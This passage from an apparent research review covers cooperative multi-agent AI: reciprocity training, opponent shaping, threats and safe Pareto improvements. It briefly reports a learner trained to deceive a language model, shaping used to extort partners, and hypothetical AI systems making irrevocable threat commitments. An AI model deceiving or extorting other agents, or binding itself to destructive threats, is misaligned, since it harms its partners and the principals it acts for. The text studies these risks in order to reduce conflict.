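All three methods use the partner's rewards, at least in training. Morri and colleagues try to avoid using them in Reciprocal Q-Augmentation. Their agent first learns a model that predicts how its partner will respond to each of its possible actions. The model compresses the history of play into a short summary of the partner's recent behaviour and combines this with the current state and a candidate action to give probabilities for the partner's next move.

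The agent also learns an ordinary Q-function, Q(s, a, b), which estimates its own return when it plays *a* and the partner plays *b*. It then estimates the partner's return by imagining that the two have swapped places. If b̂ is the partner's predicted response to *a*, the agent's two augmented functions are

Qᶜ(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) + α·Q(s, b̂, a)

Qᴰ(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) − α·Q(s, b̂, a).

They differ only in the sign of the second term and possibly the value of α. The agent trains a cooperative policy on the first and a defecting policy on the second.

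A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with α = 1 shows the effect. Suppose the model predicts that the partner will cooperate. Under Qᶜ, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting is worth 5 + 0 = 5, so the cooperative policy cooperates. Under Qᴰ, cooperating is worth 3 − 3 = 0 and defecting 5 − 0 = 5, so the defecting policy defects. If the model predicts defection, cooperating is still worth more under Qᶜ, by 5 to 2, as it is under the summed reward.

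To decide when to switch, the agent keeps a running total G, which it updates at each step:

G ← max(0, G + δ).

Here δ is how much less the partner's actual move was worth to the agent than the move it expected from a cooperator. The agent can't see the partner's policy, so it uses its own cooperative policy to estimate what a cooperator would do. In the example, each defection against the agent adds 3 points to G. If the limit were 5, the agent would respond to the second defection by defecting for a fixed number of steps, then reset G to zero and cooperate again. Since G can't fall below zero, a partner can't build up credit by cooperating for a long time.

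Morri and colleagues paired the agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Without the switch, the agent earned 0.7 a round in their Prisoner's Dilemma and PPO earned 3.7, close to the maximum of 4. They then tested the switch with policies trained beforehand and frozen, and with policies the agent learned while playing. The table gives the two players' total reward. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other.

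| Game | Highest possible | Two PPO agents | Frozen agent with PPO | Learning agent with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The players' total payoff is good evidence of cooperation in these games, because only mutual cooperation maximizes it. The agents also cooperated in self-play when the two players' payoffs differed. However, the swap requires both players to have the same actions and similar incentives, so it wouldn't suit a buyer and a seller.

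The results were less clear in a small version of the river-cleaning game. Total reward was 14 for two PPO agents, 16 for PPO with the switching agent, and 18 for PPO with the purely cooperative agent, with wide, overlapping error margins. During training, the switching agent tried to zap its partner out of the game about 60,000 times, compared with 11,000 in cooperative self-play. Morri and colleagues suggest that switching helps less when the main problem is dividing up the work.

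So far the method handles only two players. With one partner, the agent knows who defected and can punish them. In a larger group, it would have to work out who had let the river get dirty, and zapping that player would leave the group with one fewer cleaner.

### Shaping a partner that learns

Switching methods build reciprocity in by hand. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, an algorithm that shows how reciprocity can emerge from an agent's own interest. At each update, an ordinary learner adjusts its policy to do better against its partner's current policy, whereas a LOLA learner adjusts to do better against the policy its partner will have after the partner's next learning step.

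Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that define the two policies, such as the weights of two neural networks. V₁ and V₂ are the returns they produce. The symbol ∇₁ stands for the rate of change as θ₁ varies, and ∇₂ for the rate of change as θ₂ varies. If the partner is an ordinary learner with step size η, its next step is

Δθ₂ = η·∇₂V₂.

For a small step, the agent's return afterwards is approximately

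V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁.

LOLA changes θ₁ in the direction that raises this quantity. Its update is proportional to

∇₁V₁ + η·(∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the ordinary update. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how changes in the partner's policy would affect the agent's return, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how changes in the agent's policy would alter the direction in which the partner learns. Their product favours changes to the agent's policy that lead the partner to learn behaviour that benefits the agent.

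In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, let *x* be how much more likely the agent is to cooperate after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects. By cooperating, the partner loses 1 or 2 points now but gains at least 3*x* points on average in the next round, because meeting a cooperator instead of a defector is worth 3 or 4 points. The partner therefore learns to defect when *x* is near 0, and to cooperate when *x* is near 1 and the future matters enough. An ordinary learner has no reason to raise *x*, since it always loses points in the current round by cooperating, but LOLA's second term provides a reason.

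Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and learned something close to tit-for-tat in 81% of cases, while two ordinary learners averaged −1.98. In the coin game, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour.

Those results relied on each agent having access to its partner's parameters. When LOLA agents had to estimate the parameters from the partner's behaviour, the share of own-colour coins in the coin game fell to about 60%. Each LOLA agent also assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when the partner uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) also traces LOLA's failures to agents expecting their partners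 to comply. LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for large language models.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, kept the idea but dropped the simulated learning step. They assume that the partner tries to maximise its own return and is more likely to choose actions with higher expected returns. Those expected returns depend on what the agent does later, so the agent can make one of the partner's actions more attractive by treating the partner well afterwards.

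The method works with advantages. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average in the same situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely when the agent's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces that advantage with

A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] · A₂(t),

where the sum runs over all earlier steps *k*.

- A₁(t) is the agent's own advantage at the current step, as in ordinary training.
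- The sum in brackets records how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far. The discount factor γ gives recent steps more weight.
- A₂(t) is the partner's advantage at the current step, so it is positive when the current actions are good for the partner.
- β sets the strength of the extra term. At zero, the method reduces to ordinary selfish training.

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for the partner, and βγ is 1. If the sum over the past is +0.5, the combined value is −1 + 0.5 × 3 = +0.5, and the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. If the sum is −0.5, the combined value is −2.5, and the agent becomes less likely to cooperate. A negative sum also raises the combined value of actions that hurt the partner. Duque and colleagues found that the policy trained in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma closely resembled tit-for-tat.

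They also proved that LOLA's extra term has a similar form to theirs, and that their own term is zero when the players are in a Nash equilibrium. Two reciprocating agents therefore stay stable, but two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the method does not move them away from defection.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula to more than two players by adding one such term for each other player. But every term uses the same sum over the past, so harm done by one of these players counts against all of them.

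### Results with language models

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it in Trust-and-Split, where players exchange messages and divide coins whose values are private. Each cell in the table gives the average reward per round for the agent named on the left.

| Agent | Against summed reward | Against selfish | Against Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
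| Summed reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Selfish | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

Against a selfish partner, the Advantage Alignment agent earns 26.2 while its partner earns 30.0. That is only 1.3 points less than a selfish agent would earn in its place, whereas an agent trained on summed rewards earns 10 points less. But the Advantage Alignment agent scores lower in self-play, 41.6 compared with 49.9 for the agent trained on summed rewards. A principal choosing between these two agents would do better with Advantage Alignment if slightly more than half the partners were selfish and the rest were copies of the chosen agent.

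Much of the lost return comes from unreliable training. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5, as selfish agents do, the other six must have averaged about 46. A developer could discard the failed runs before release, which would reduce the loss to about 4 points a round.

Two principals who can choose only summed-reward or selfish agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Advantage Alignment changes this. In the table, it is the best of the three responses to itself, so if both principals use it, neither gains by switching to a selfish agent. Two selfish agents are also in equilibrium, which makes the choice between Advantage Alignment and a selfish agent more like a Stag Hunt. The risk of choosing Advantage Alignment is small, since it does better than a selfish agent if the chance of meeting another Advantage Alignment agent is above about 10%. This calculation assumes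 that agents from different companies would cooperate as well as agents from the same training run, which were the only pairs that Piche and colleagues tested.

Against the unconditional cooperators trained on summed rewards, the agent earned 44.9 and the cooperators earned 37.1, a result Piche and colleagues describe as partly exploitative. The two greedy runs probably explain some of the gap, because these cooperators earn only 17.5 against a fully selfish agent. A selfish agent earned 30.0 with the same partner, so the cooperators still did better on average than they would have by acting selfishly. In the related game without messages, the agent earned 134 against a hard-coded cooperator, which earned 102.7.

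As a stronger test, Piche and colleagues froze the trained agents and trained a new selfish learner against them. The same procedure had taught a learner to deceive GPT-OSS-120B. The learner trained against the Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate, because that earned it the most. This result held on average over eight runs, but a learner using a different algorithm might still find a weakness. Prompting the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the two games about dividing items.

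The training needed two additions to work with language models. One was a buffer of earlier versions of the agent, from which the trainer drew the agent's partner in about half the games. The other estimated advantages by playing several games with identical random events and comparing each result with the average of the others. Piche and colleagues removed each addition in turn and measured average reward in self-play over three runs.

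| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Dividing items, no messages | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer of earlier agents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison between matched games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No alignment term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the alignment term was essential in all three games. Without it, every run ended in greedy play, so training against older versions of the agent didn't produce reciprocity by itself. The buffer mattered in the game without messages, and the matched games mattered in Trust-and-Split, where chance has more influence on the score.

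The term's strength, β, also needs tuning. If β is too small, the agents become greedy. If it is too large, they can raise the combined value by making their own advantages negative, which defeats the purpose. When Piche and colleagues tried the Trust-and-Split settings on another model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, without retuning them, the model's output became malformed in all three runs. The evidence for language models therefore comes from one small model family from 2024, in two-player games.

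### When shaping becomes exploitation

An agent that can teach its partner to cooperate may also be able to teach it to accept a bad deal. LOLA's results show some of this. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a LOLA agent paired with an ordinary learner earned −1.28, while its partner earned −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners paired with each other, which earned −1.99 each, but LOLA gained more. Foerster and colleagues describe LOLA as a way to exploit an ordinary learner and expect that LOLA can be exploited too. A more elaborate version of LOLA gained nothing against the original, but they leave open whether a broader search for weaknesses would succeed.

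In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) train an agent to shape the learning of others "to its own advantage". Their method, COALA-PG, treats a long series of games as one game, during which the partner keeps updating its policy. The agent remembers the whole series and maximises its own total reward over it, so it can accept a loss in an early game if what the partner learns from that game raises the agent's later rewards.

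The partner learns from a batch of games played in parallel, so a single action in one game only slightly changes what it learns, but that change affects every game in the next batch. COALA-PG therefore credits an action with the agent's later rewards across the whole batch, and sums the contributions from all the games instead of averaging them. Earlier methods gave too much weight to the current game and tended to lose the signal from the partner's learning.

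This objective does not reward fair outcomes. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the extortionate agent earned more against a learning partner than tit-for-tat did, so training an agent only to profit from ordinary learners would reward extortion. Piche and colleagues cite ShapeLLM, a 2025 method for language models in repeated matrix games, as evidence that an agent can use shaping to steer opponents into outcomes where it exploits them.

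This is a serious objection to shaping as a general way to produce cooperation, but its force depends on the training partners. For example, extortion does badly in self-play, and Piche and colleagues trained their agents against current and past versions of themselves, which were also learning to retaliate. Meulemans and colleagues report that their method leads to cooperation in standard social dilemmas. They also report that, in earlier work, adding one learning-aware agent to a group of ordinary learners often improved everyone's outcome.

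The results also give a principal reason not to deploy an ordinary learner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a LOLA agent earned more than an ordinary learner did, whether the partner used LOLA or ordinary learning. An agent that keeps learning while it interacts with unfamiliar agents needs some protection against being trained to accept lower payoffs.

### What each method has to observe

The methods differ most in what they need to know about the partner, both in training and once the agent is in use.

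| Method | Needed for training | Needed during play |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | Both players' rewards | The state and the partner's actions, plus a way to estimate the partner's gains |
| Consequentialist conditional cooperation | Both players' rewards | The agent's own rewards |
| Learning tit-for-tat | Learns during play | The state and both players' actions and rewards |
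| Reciprocal Q-Augmentation | The state, both players' actions and the agent's own rewards | The state and both players' actions |
| LOLA | The partner's returns and its parameters, or an estimate of them | Nothing extra once learning stops |
| Advantage Alignment | The partner's advantages, which depend on its rewards | Nothing beyond the agent's ordinary observations |
| COALA-PG | Partners that learn, and a record of many games with them | A memory of earlier games with the same partner |

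Reciprocal Q-Augmentation appears to need the least information about a partner's goals. Morri and colleagues say it needs no access to the partner's policy, but one of their training formulas uses the partner's action probabilities. An agent that couldn't see those probabilities would have to predict them.

A developer who trains by self-play controls both players and can read both rewards, so they can use methods that need the partner's rewards in training. But if the agent then meets a partner whose goals differ from the ones in training, it may mistake honest pursuit of another goal for defection, or fail to recognise an exploiter.

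Asking the other principal for its goals also gives it a reason to exaggerate, because an agent that maximises the sum of returns will give more to a partner that claims to value everything highly. Clifton and Riché describe the assumption that agents know each other's reward functions as perhaps their most restrictive. They suggest letting agents reason under uncertainty about their partners' rewards, or designing rules that give principals a reason to report honestly.

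## Does refusing to be exploited make destructive conflict more likely?

The training methods described so far protect an agent by having it stop cooperating with a partner, or harm that partner, when it detects a defection. This response can start a conflict that neither side wants. An agent may mistake an accident for a defection, or clash with a partner that has a different idea of a fair deal. It may also carry out a threat against a partner that no threat would have deterred.

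### Mistakes between reciprocating agents

Suppose two tit-for-tat agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and each makes the wrong move with a small probability ε. Both cooperate until one defects by mistake. The other copies that defection in the next round, but by then the first has gone back to cooperating. They then take turns defecting, each earning 5 in one round and 0 in the next, until one of them makes another mistake.

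To find the long-run average, let *c*, *a* and *d* be the shares of rounds in which both cooperate, only one cooperates, and both defect. A mistake by either agent ends mutual cooperation, which happens with a probability of about 2ε per round. During the alternation, the agent whose turn it is to defect may cooperate instead, which restores mutual cooperation. Or the other agent may defect, which leaves both defecting. Each of these has a probability of about ε. From mutual defection, a mistake by either agent restarts the alternation, again with a probability of about 2ε. In the long run, the agents must enter each condition as often as they leave it, so

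2ε·c = ε·a and 2ε·d = ε·a.

The agents therefore spend half of all rounds alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. Each earns an average of

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

Rarer mistakes delay the fall from 3 to 2.25 but don't prevent it, because the error rate cancels out. With an error rate of 1%, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds. Misreading the partner's move has the same effect as making a wrong move, because the agent then copies a move its partner didn't make.

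Two grim-trigger agents do worse, since a single mistake ends their cooperation permanently. With an error rate of 1% per move, their chance of still cooperating after 100 rounds is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Once cooperation ends, their average payoff falls towards 1. The grim-trigger agents in the coin game failed similarly when they mistook harmless moves for defections.

Forgiveness prevents most of the loss. If each agent answers a defection by cooperating anyway with probability *g*, the alternation ends with probability *g* in each round, so it lasts 1/*g* rounds on average. Each agent loses half a point per round of alternation, which comes to 1.5 points per mistake when *g* is one third. With one mistake every 50 rounds, each agent averages about 2.97 points per round.

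The forgiving agent steadily loses points to defectors. Over 100 rounds against always-defect, it earns 66 points, while strict tit-for-tat earns 99. There is also a limit to how forgiving an agent can safely be. A partner that defects once gains 2 points immediately and loses an average of 3(1 − *g*) in the next round. If *g* is more than one third, the partner gains by defecting occasionally, and a partner that learns will discover this. An agent that retaliates only after two defections in a row ignores isolated mistakes, but it earned only 12 points in ten rounds against a partner that defected every other round and again at the end.

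A false alarm in the Prisoner's Dilemma loses players a few points, but it can do far more harm when punishments are more destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false. Under a policy of certain retaliation, the Soviet Union would have retaliated for an attack that never happened.

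### Disagreement about what counts as cooperation

Two agents can also fail without either making a mistake if each cooperates by its own standard. One example is the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, which pays the players 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues trained LOLA agents on the repeated game 40 times. They also trained tit-for-tat agents whose cooperative policy maximised either the total return or a welfare function that penalises inequality.

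| Agents | Training runs | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Same | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA | Separate | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both using the total | Separate | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both penalising inequality | Separate | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | Separate | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Nearly all the pairs of LOLA agents trained together came close to always playing Bach, always playing Stravinsky or alternating between the two. Alternating gives the agents returns of 3 and 1.5, which maximizes the product of their returns, so there is a principled reason to choose it too.

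These results are poor even compared with the players' security values, the average payoffs they can guarantee themselves whatever the other player does. Player 1 can guarantee itself 1.33 by choosing Bach at random a third of the time, and player 2 can guarantee itself 0.67 by choosing it at random two thirds of the time. The LOLA agents from separate runs earned about these amounts. The mismatched tit-for-tat agents earned nothing, although their designers had built them to withstand selfish partners.

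In this game, the tit-for-tat agents had no other cooperative policy to try, but they didn't treat each other as defectors. In the follow-up paper, *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny and colleagues added a variant of the coin game in which such agents did punish each other. Both players must step on some coins together to collect them. These coins produce the largest total payoff but benefit one player more. The other player can also collect certain coins alone, which a welfare function that gives weight to equality occasionally allows. The tit-for-tat agents classified some of these moves as defection and retaliated, although the partner was following an impartial rule.

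The working draft proposes that agents accept several welfare functions. Before play, each agent announces a list of those it accepts. If the lists overlap, the agents pick a welfare function at random from the overlap and play the matching policies. Otherwise, each agent uses its own favourite. The table gives the results when player 1 prefers the largest total and player 2 prefers equality.

| | Player 2 accepts both | Player 2 insists on equality |
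|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts both | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 insists on the total | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken. If both players are flexible, player 1 can gain a point by insisting, and player 2 can gain half a point by doing the same. If both insist, they get nothing. The flexible agent is therefore more robust against strangers but easier to exploit. This trade-off arises only because the players prefer different outcomes. If they cared only about making the same choice, they could accept every option without losing anything.

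In the follow-up paper, the agents adjust during play instead of announcing lists. When a partner behaves unexpectedly, the agent first checks whether another welfare function on its own list explains the behaviour. If one does, the agent picks again from the list. It punishes the partner only if none does. In the repeated Bach or Stravinsky game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common. But an agent that would accept either function ended up following the one that a stubborn partner insisted on. Stastny and colleagues conclude that flexibility alone can't remove this trade-off.

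A designer can still limit how much a flexible agent gives up by leaving unreasonable terms off the list. Suppose one agreement gives the players 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11. No impartial welfare function would choose the second, because swapping the players' places turns it into 11 and 1, which is worse for both than 15 and 10. An agent can refuse such terms and stay flexible about the rest. In Bach or Stravinsky, a flexible player 1 still gets at least 2 and a flexible player 2 at least 1 from any partner that sticks to one of the two welfare functions. Both amounts exceed the players' security values, so flexibility seems to sacrifice little here. It would be harder in practice, because the method assumes that the agents know each other's rewards and that the designers have listed the right functions.

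### Threats that fail to deter

The following version of Chicken is an illustration, with a crash that is far worse than any other outcome:

| | Partner yields | Partner dares |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent dares | 4, 1 | −100, −100 |

Suppose the partner moves first and the agent can respond. If the agent always yields, its partner will dare, earning 4 instead of 3, and the agent will get 1. Now suppose the agent yields to a partner that yields, but answers a dare by daring back with probability *p*. For the partner, daring is now worth

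4(1 − p) − 100p = 4 − 104p.

This is less than 3 when *p* is above 1/104, or just under 1%. So a very small chance of retaliation is enough to deter a rational partner and raise the agent's return from 1 to 3.

Some partners can't be deterred, perhaps because they have already bound themselves to dare or don't believe the threat. If *p* is 1%, the expected joint return with such a partner is

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × (−200) = 2.95,

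compared with 5 if the agent had yielded. The agent's own expected return falls from 1 to −0.01.

Whether the threat is worthwhile on average depends on how common these partners are. If they make up a share *q* of all partners, the agent averages 3(1 − *q*) − 0.01*q* with the threat, which is better than 1 unless *q* is above about 66%. The average joint return is also higher with the threat unless *q* is above about 33%. At a share of 10%, the threat raises both the principal's and the group's average return, even though it causes a crash in one encounter in a thousand.

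Stronger threats make accidents much more harmful. Suppose two agents both plan to yield, but each dares by mistake 1% of the time and always dares back when the other dares. They crash in about 2% of encounters, and each averages a payoff of 0.95 instead of 3. If they dared back only 1% of the time, the same mistakes would reduce their average payoffs very little.

A partner that can't be deterred may itself be trying to avoid exploitation. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each commits before it can verify what the other has done, their demands will be incompatible. Making the commitments revocable might prevent this, but each system may keep its own unconditional, reasoning that the other will demand more from an opponent it knows will back down. The agents then reach the worst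 outcome because neither was willing to yield.

### Scoring rare disasters

The threat improves both averages in the example, so an objective based on averages would select it. A designer who wants to avoid disasters needs a different measure. It could be the minimum, which is the agent's expected return with the worst partner in some set, or a tail average, such as the mean of the worst 1% of outcomes. (Financial analysts call this expected shortfall or conditional value at risk.) If 10% of partners cannot be deterred, the two policies score as follows.

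| Agent's response to a dare | Mean return | Return with the worst partner | Average of the worst 1% of encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dares back 1% of the time | 2.70 | −0.01 | −9.1 |

The second policy's worst 1% of encounters consists of all its crashes, which make up 0.1% of encounters, and another 0.9% with a return of 1. Yielding has the higher average return over the worst encounters whenever these make up less than about 15% of all encounters.

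The minimum doesn't account for how likely the worst partner is, and a single partner that ruins every game would give all agents the same score. The tail average accounts for likelihood, but the tester has to estimate how common each kind of partner is. Both measures also favour always yielding in this example, which any partner can exploit, so they can supplement a measure of exploitation but can't replace it. If a disaster mainly harms bystanders, the agent's own return won't show it, so the tester must count disasters directly.

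Ordinary testing can miss such rare events. Piche and colleagues played 256 games per seed for each pairing, which is reasonable for measuring an average. If one encounter in a thousand ends in a crash, 256 encounters have a 77% chance of containing none. A tester needs about 3,000 encounters without a crash to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. Crashes that do occur lower the average only slightly, from 2.80 to 2.70.

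Playing more games doesn't help if the test population contains no partner that ignores threats. A better test starts the game after the partner has dared. The agent then crashes once in a hundred games instead of once in a thousand, and the tester can multiply this rate by the estimated share of such partners. That estimate may still be badly wrong for partners that don't exist yet.

### Making conflict less costly

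Flexibility and forgiveness both make conflict less likely by having the agent concede more. A different idea is to reduce the harm when bargaining fails, without changing how much the agent concedes. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) suggested giving an agent an additional, "meaningless" goal that would draw threats away from what its principal really cares about.

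*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a business dispute. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his AI agent to care about Alice burning $100 exactly as much as it cares about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same to carry out and is just as likely to work, but if she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

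Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 in sales, his agent refuses one threat in ten, and Alice always follows through when it refuses. The change reduces Bob's expected damage from threats she carries out from $100 per threat to zero. Alice is no worse off, so she has no reason to resist the change. Bob's agent still gives in nine times out of ten, so he is just as easy to exploit as before.

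The agent has to respond to both kinds of threat the same way. If it gave in less often when Alice threatened to burn money, she would go back to making threats about advertisements. Equal treatment leaves her indifferent between the two, so the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests having the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal. Alice must also believe that the agent really has this goal. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides will rarely know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is to the other.

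### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, put the idea in a general form. In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to an expert commission. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. An armed country facing an unarmed one gets 5 while the other gets −5, so each commission does better by arming whatever the other does. When both sides make the same choice about arming, the payoffs to the countries are these:

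| | Both armed | Both unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Left to themselves, the commissions will arm, and they may go to war. The countries therefore agree to forbid armies and to reward their commissions as if two unarmed demands were as bad as a war. Each commission's incentives are unchanged, so it should make a demand in the same circumstances as before. What would have been a war is now two unarmed leaders in the desert, and each country gets 1 instead of −3.

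If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, the countries average 0.75 each by default and 1 each under the new instructions. They don't need to know these probabilities, because the change never makes either country worse off, however often the commissions make demands. The change is therefore a *safe* Pareto improvement, so the countries can agree to it without agreeing on who should get the desert.

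The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play.
- They play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if renaming the moves, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant turns one into the other.
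- The instructions are public and binding, and each country's instructions apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet for AI agents. Two rival developers would each have to verify the instructions given to the other's agent and be confident that nobody could change them later.

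### Why an agent might refuse

A change that benefits everyone can still fail if it affects what the parties demand. If conflict becomes harmless, an agent has less reason to moderate its demands, just as an insured driver has less reason to be careful. Its partner may foresee this and refuse to take part. A 2026 post listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk describes this as one of three obstacles to safe Pareto improvements. The other two are that opting out may signal aggressiveness, which can be an advantage, and that the parties may disagree about which improvement to adopt.

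The Center's research agenda considers two conditions that might prevent inflated demands. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same amount whether or not its partner takes part. Foreknowledge independence also requires the agent to demand what it would have demanded had it known in advance that its partner would not take part. Suppose an agent always demands 60%, but only because it expects conflict to do little damage, and would otherwise have demanded 50%. It satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. Researchers haven't settled which of the two is necessary.

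*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies renegotiation, a form of this idea. Each agent bargains as it would have anyway. If the result is conflict, each proposes an outcome that is better for both, and they adopt it if their proposals match. Suppose one system demands half of a successor's values, while another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it is refused. With renegotiation, each system still makes its original demand, but if they clash, they fight without the device. Agents could also agree to accept the result of a simulated war. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

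DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which each agent would prefer to join such a scheme, and under which none would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything. Their proof assumes that agents commit independently, can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different partners, and don't expect partners outside the scheme to bargain harder against agents inside it. The Center considers all three assumptions open to question. It also reports that one of the paper's algorithms can be exploited because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally. Making the offer conditional appears to solve the problem, but the Center has not yet confirmed this formally.

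The basic justification for safe Pareto improvements is also incomplete, because something better than the agents' default way of bargaining isn't necessarily the best option. A principal who can rewrite an agent's instructions might prefer to change the agent's demands instead.

### Recent tests and extensions

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like a real one. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a threat to the principal and an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money. Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked badly. The best method was fine-tuning the model to respond to the money-burning threat as it had to the original one.

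A three-step procedure worked nearly as well. The model first checks whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites any such threat as the corresponding ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten version. Each step uses a separate prompt, so the final prompt doesn't reveal that the original threat was harmless. If it did, the model might refuse more often, and Alice would go back to her advertisements.

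The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In scenarios that involved burning money but no threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuned models. These results show the behaviour is possible, but the models were old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and they could only give in or refuse. The researchers also didn't test whether a threatening agent would switch to the harmless threat.

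In the newest theoretical work, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for more situations in which safe Pareto improvements exist. Players choose symbolic moves in a "token game" and commit in advance to what they will really do after each result. In one version of Chicken, each player loses 9 in a crash, a lone darer gets 5 and the other player 1, and both get 3 if both swerve. The second player can also concede completely, which gives the players 8 and 0. Nobody would normally choose to concede, but the players can use that option to carry out their agreement. If only the first player dares in the token game, the second really concedes and receives a payment of 3, so they finish with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. The other results improve in a similar way. After a token crash, for example, each player loses only 2, because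 they really crash only some of the time.

This method fails in the version of Chicken where a crash is worth −100. The total payoff is already largest when both players yield, so their payoffs of 3 must stay the same. Any change that preserves the structure of the game and raises the −100 towards 3 must also lower the payoff of 4 for daring alone towards 3. This makes the player who dares alone worse off, and payments between the players can't solve the problem.

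Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outsider. In the same game, the players would agree always to yield in reality and to settle the token result with money. After a token crash, each would pay the outsider 103, leaving each with −100 as before, but without a real crash. The outsider would buy the right to these payments in advance, and the players would share the price. Both would be better off because they would receive this money whatever happened. But the scheme assumes that players can make payments of any size, and that money can substitute for everything a crash would destroy. The players must also make no other commitments before the sale, and must not learn the price until after they have played.

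In tests on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine moves per player, allowing payments between players made safe Pareto improvements much more common and more valuable. Payments also tended to make it harder to choose between these improvements, because players could then argue about how to divide the gains.

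## Which objective matters more for safety among powerful agents?

The safety argument for exploitation-robust cooperation depends on three expectations about powerful agents. Different developers will build them for different principals, so nobody will choose every agent's policy. Principals will retrain or replace agents that others exploit, so a population of unconditional cooperators won't last. And a few catastrophic conflicts could do more harm than many small inefficiencies. If all three are right, a high collective return in self-play is weak evidence of safety. The first two hold only under certain conditions, and the third depends on how often capable agents would fight.

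### Will anyone choose all the policies?

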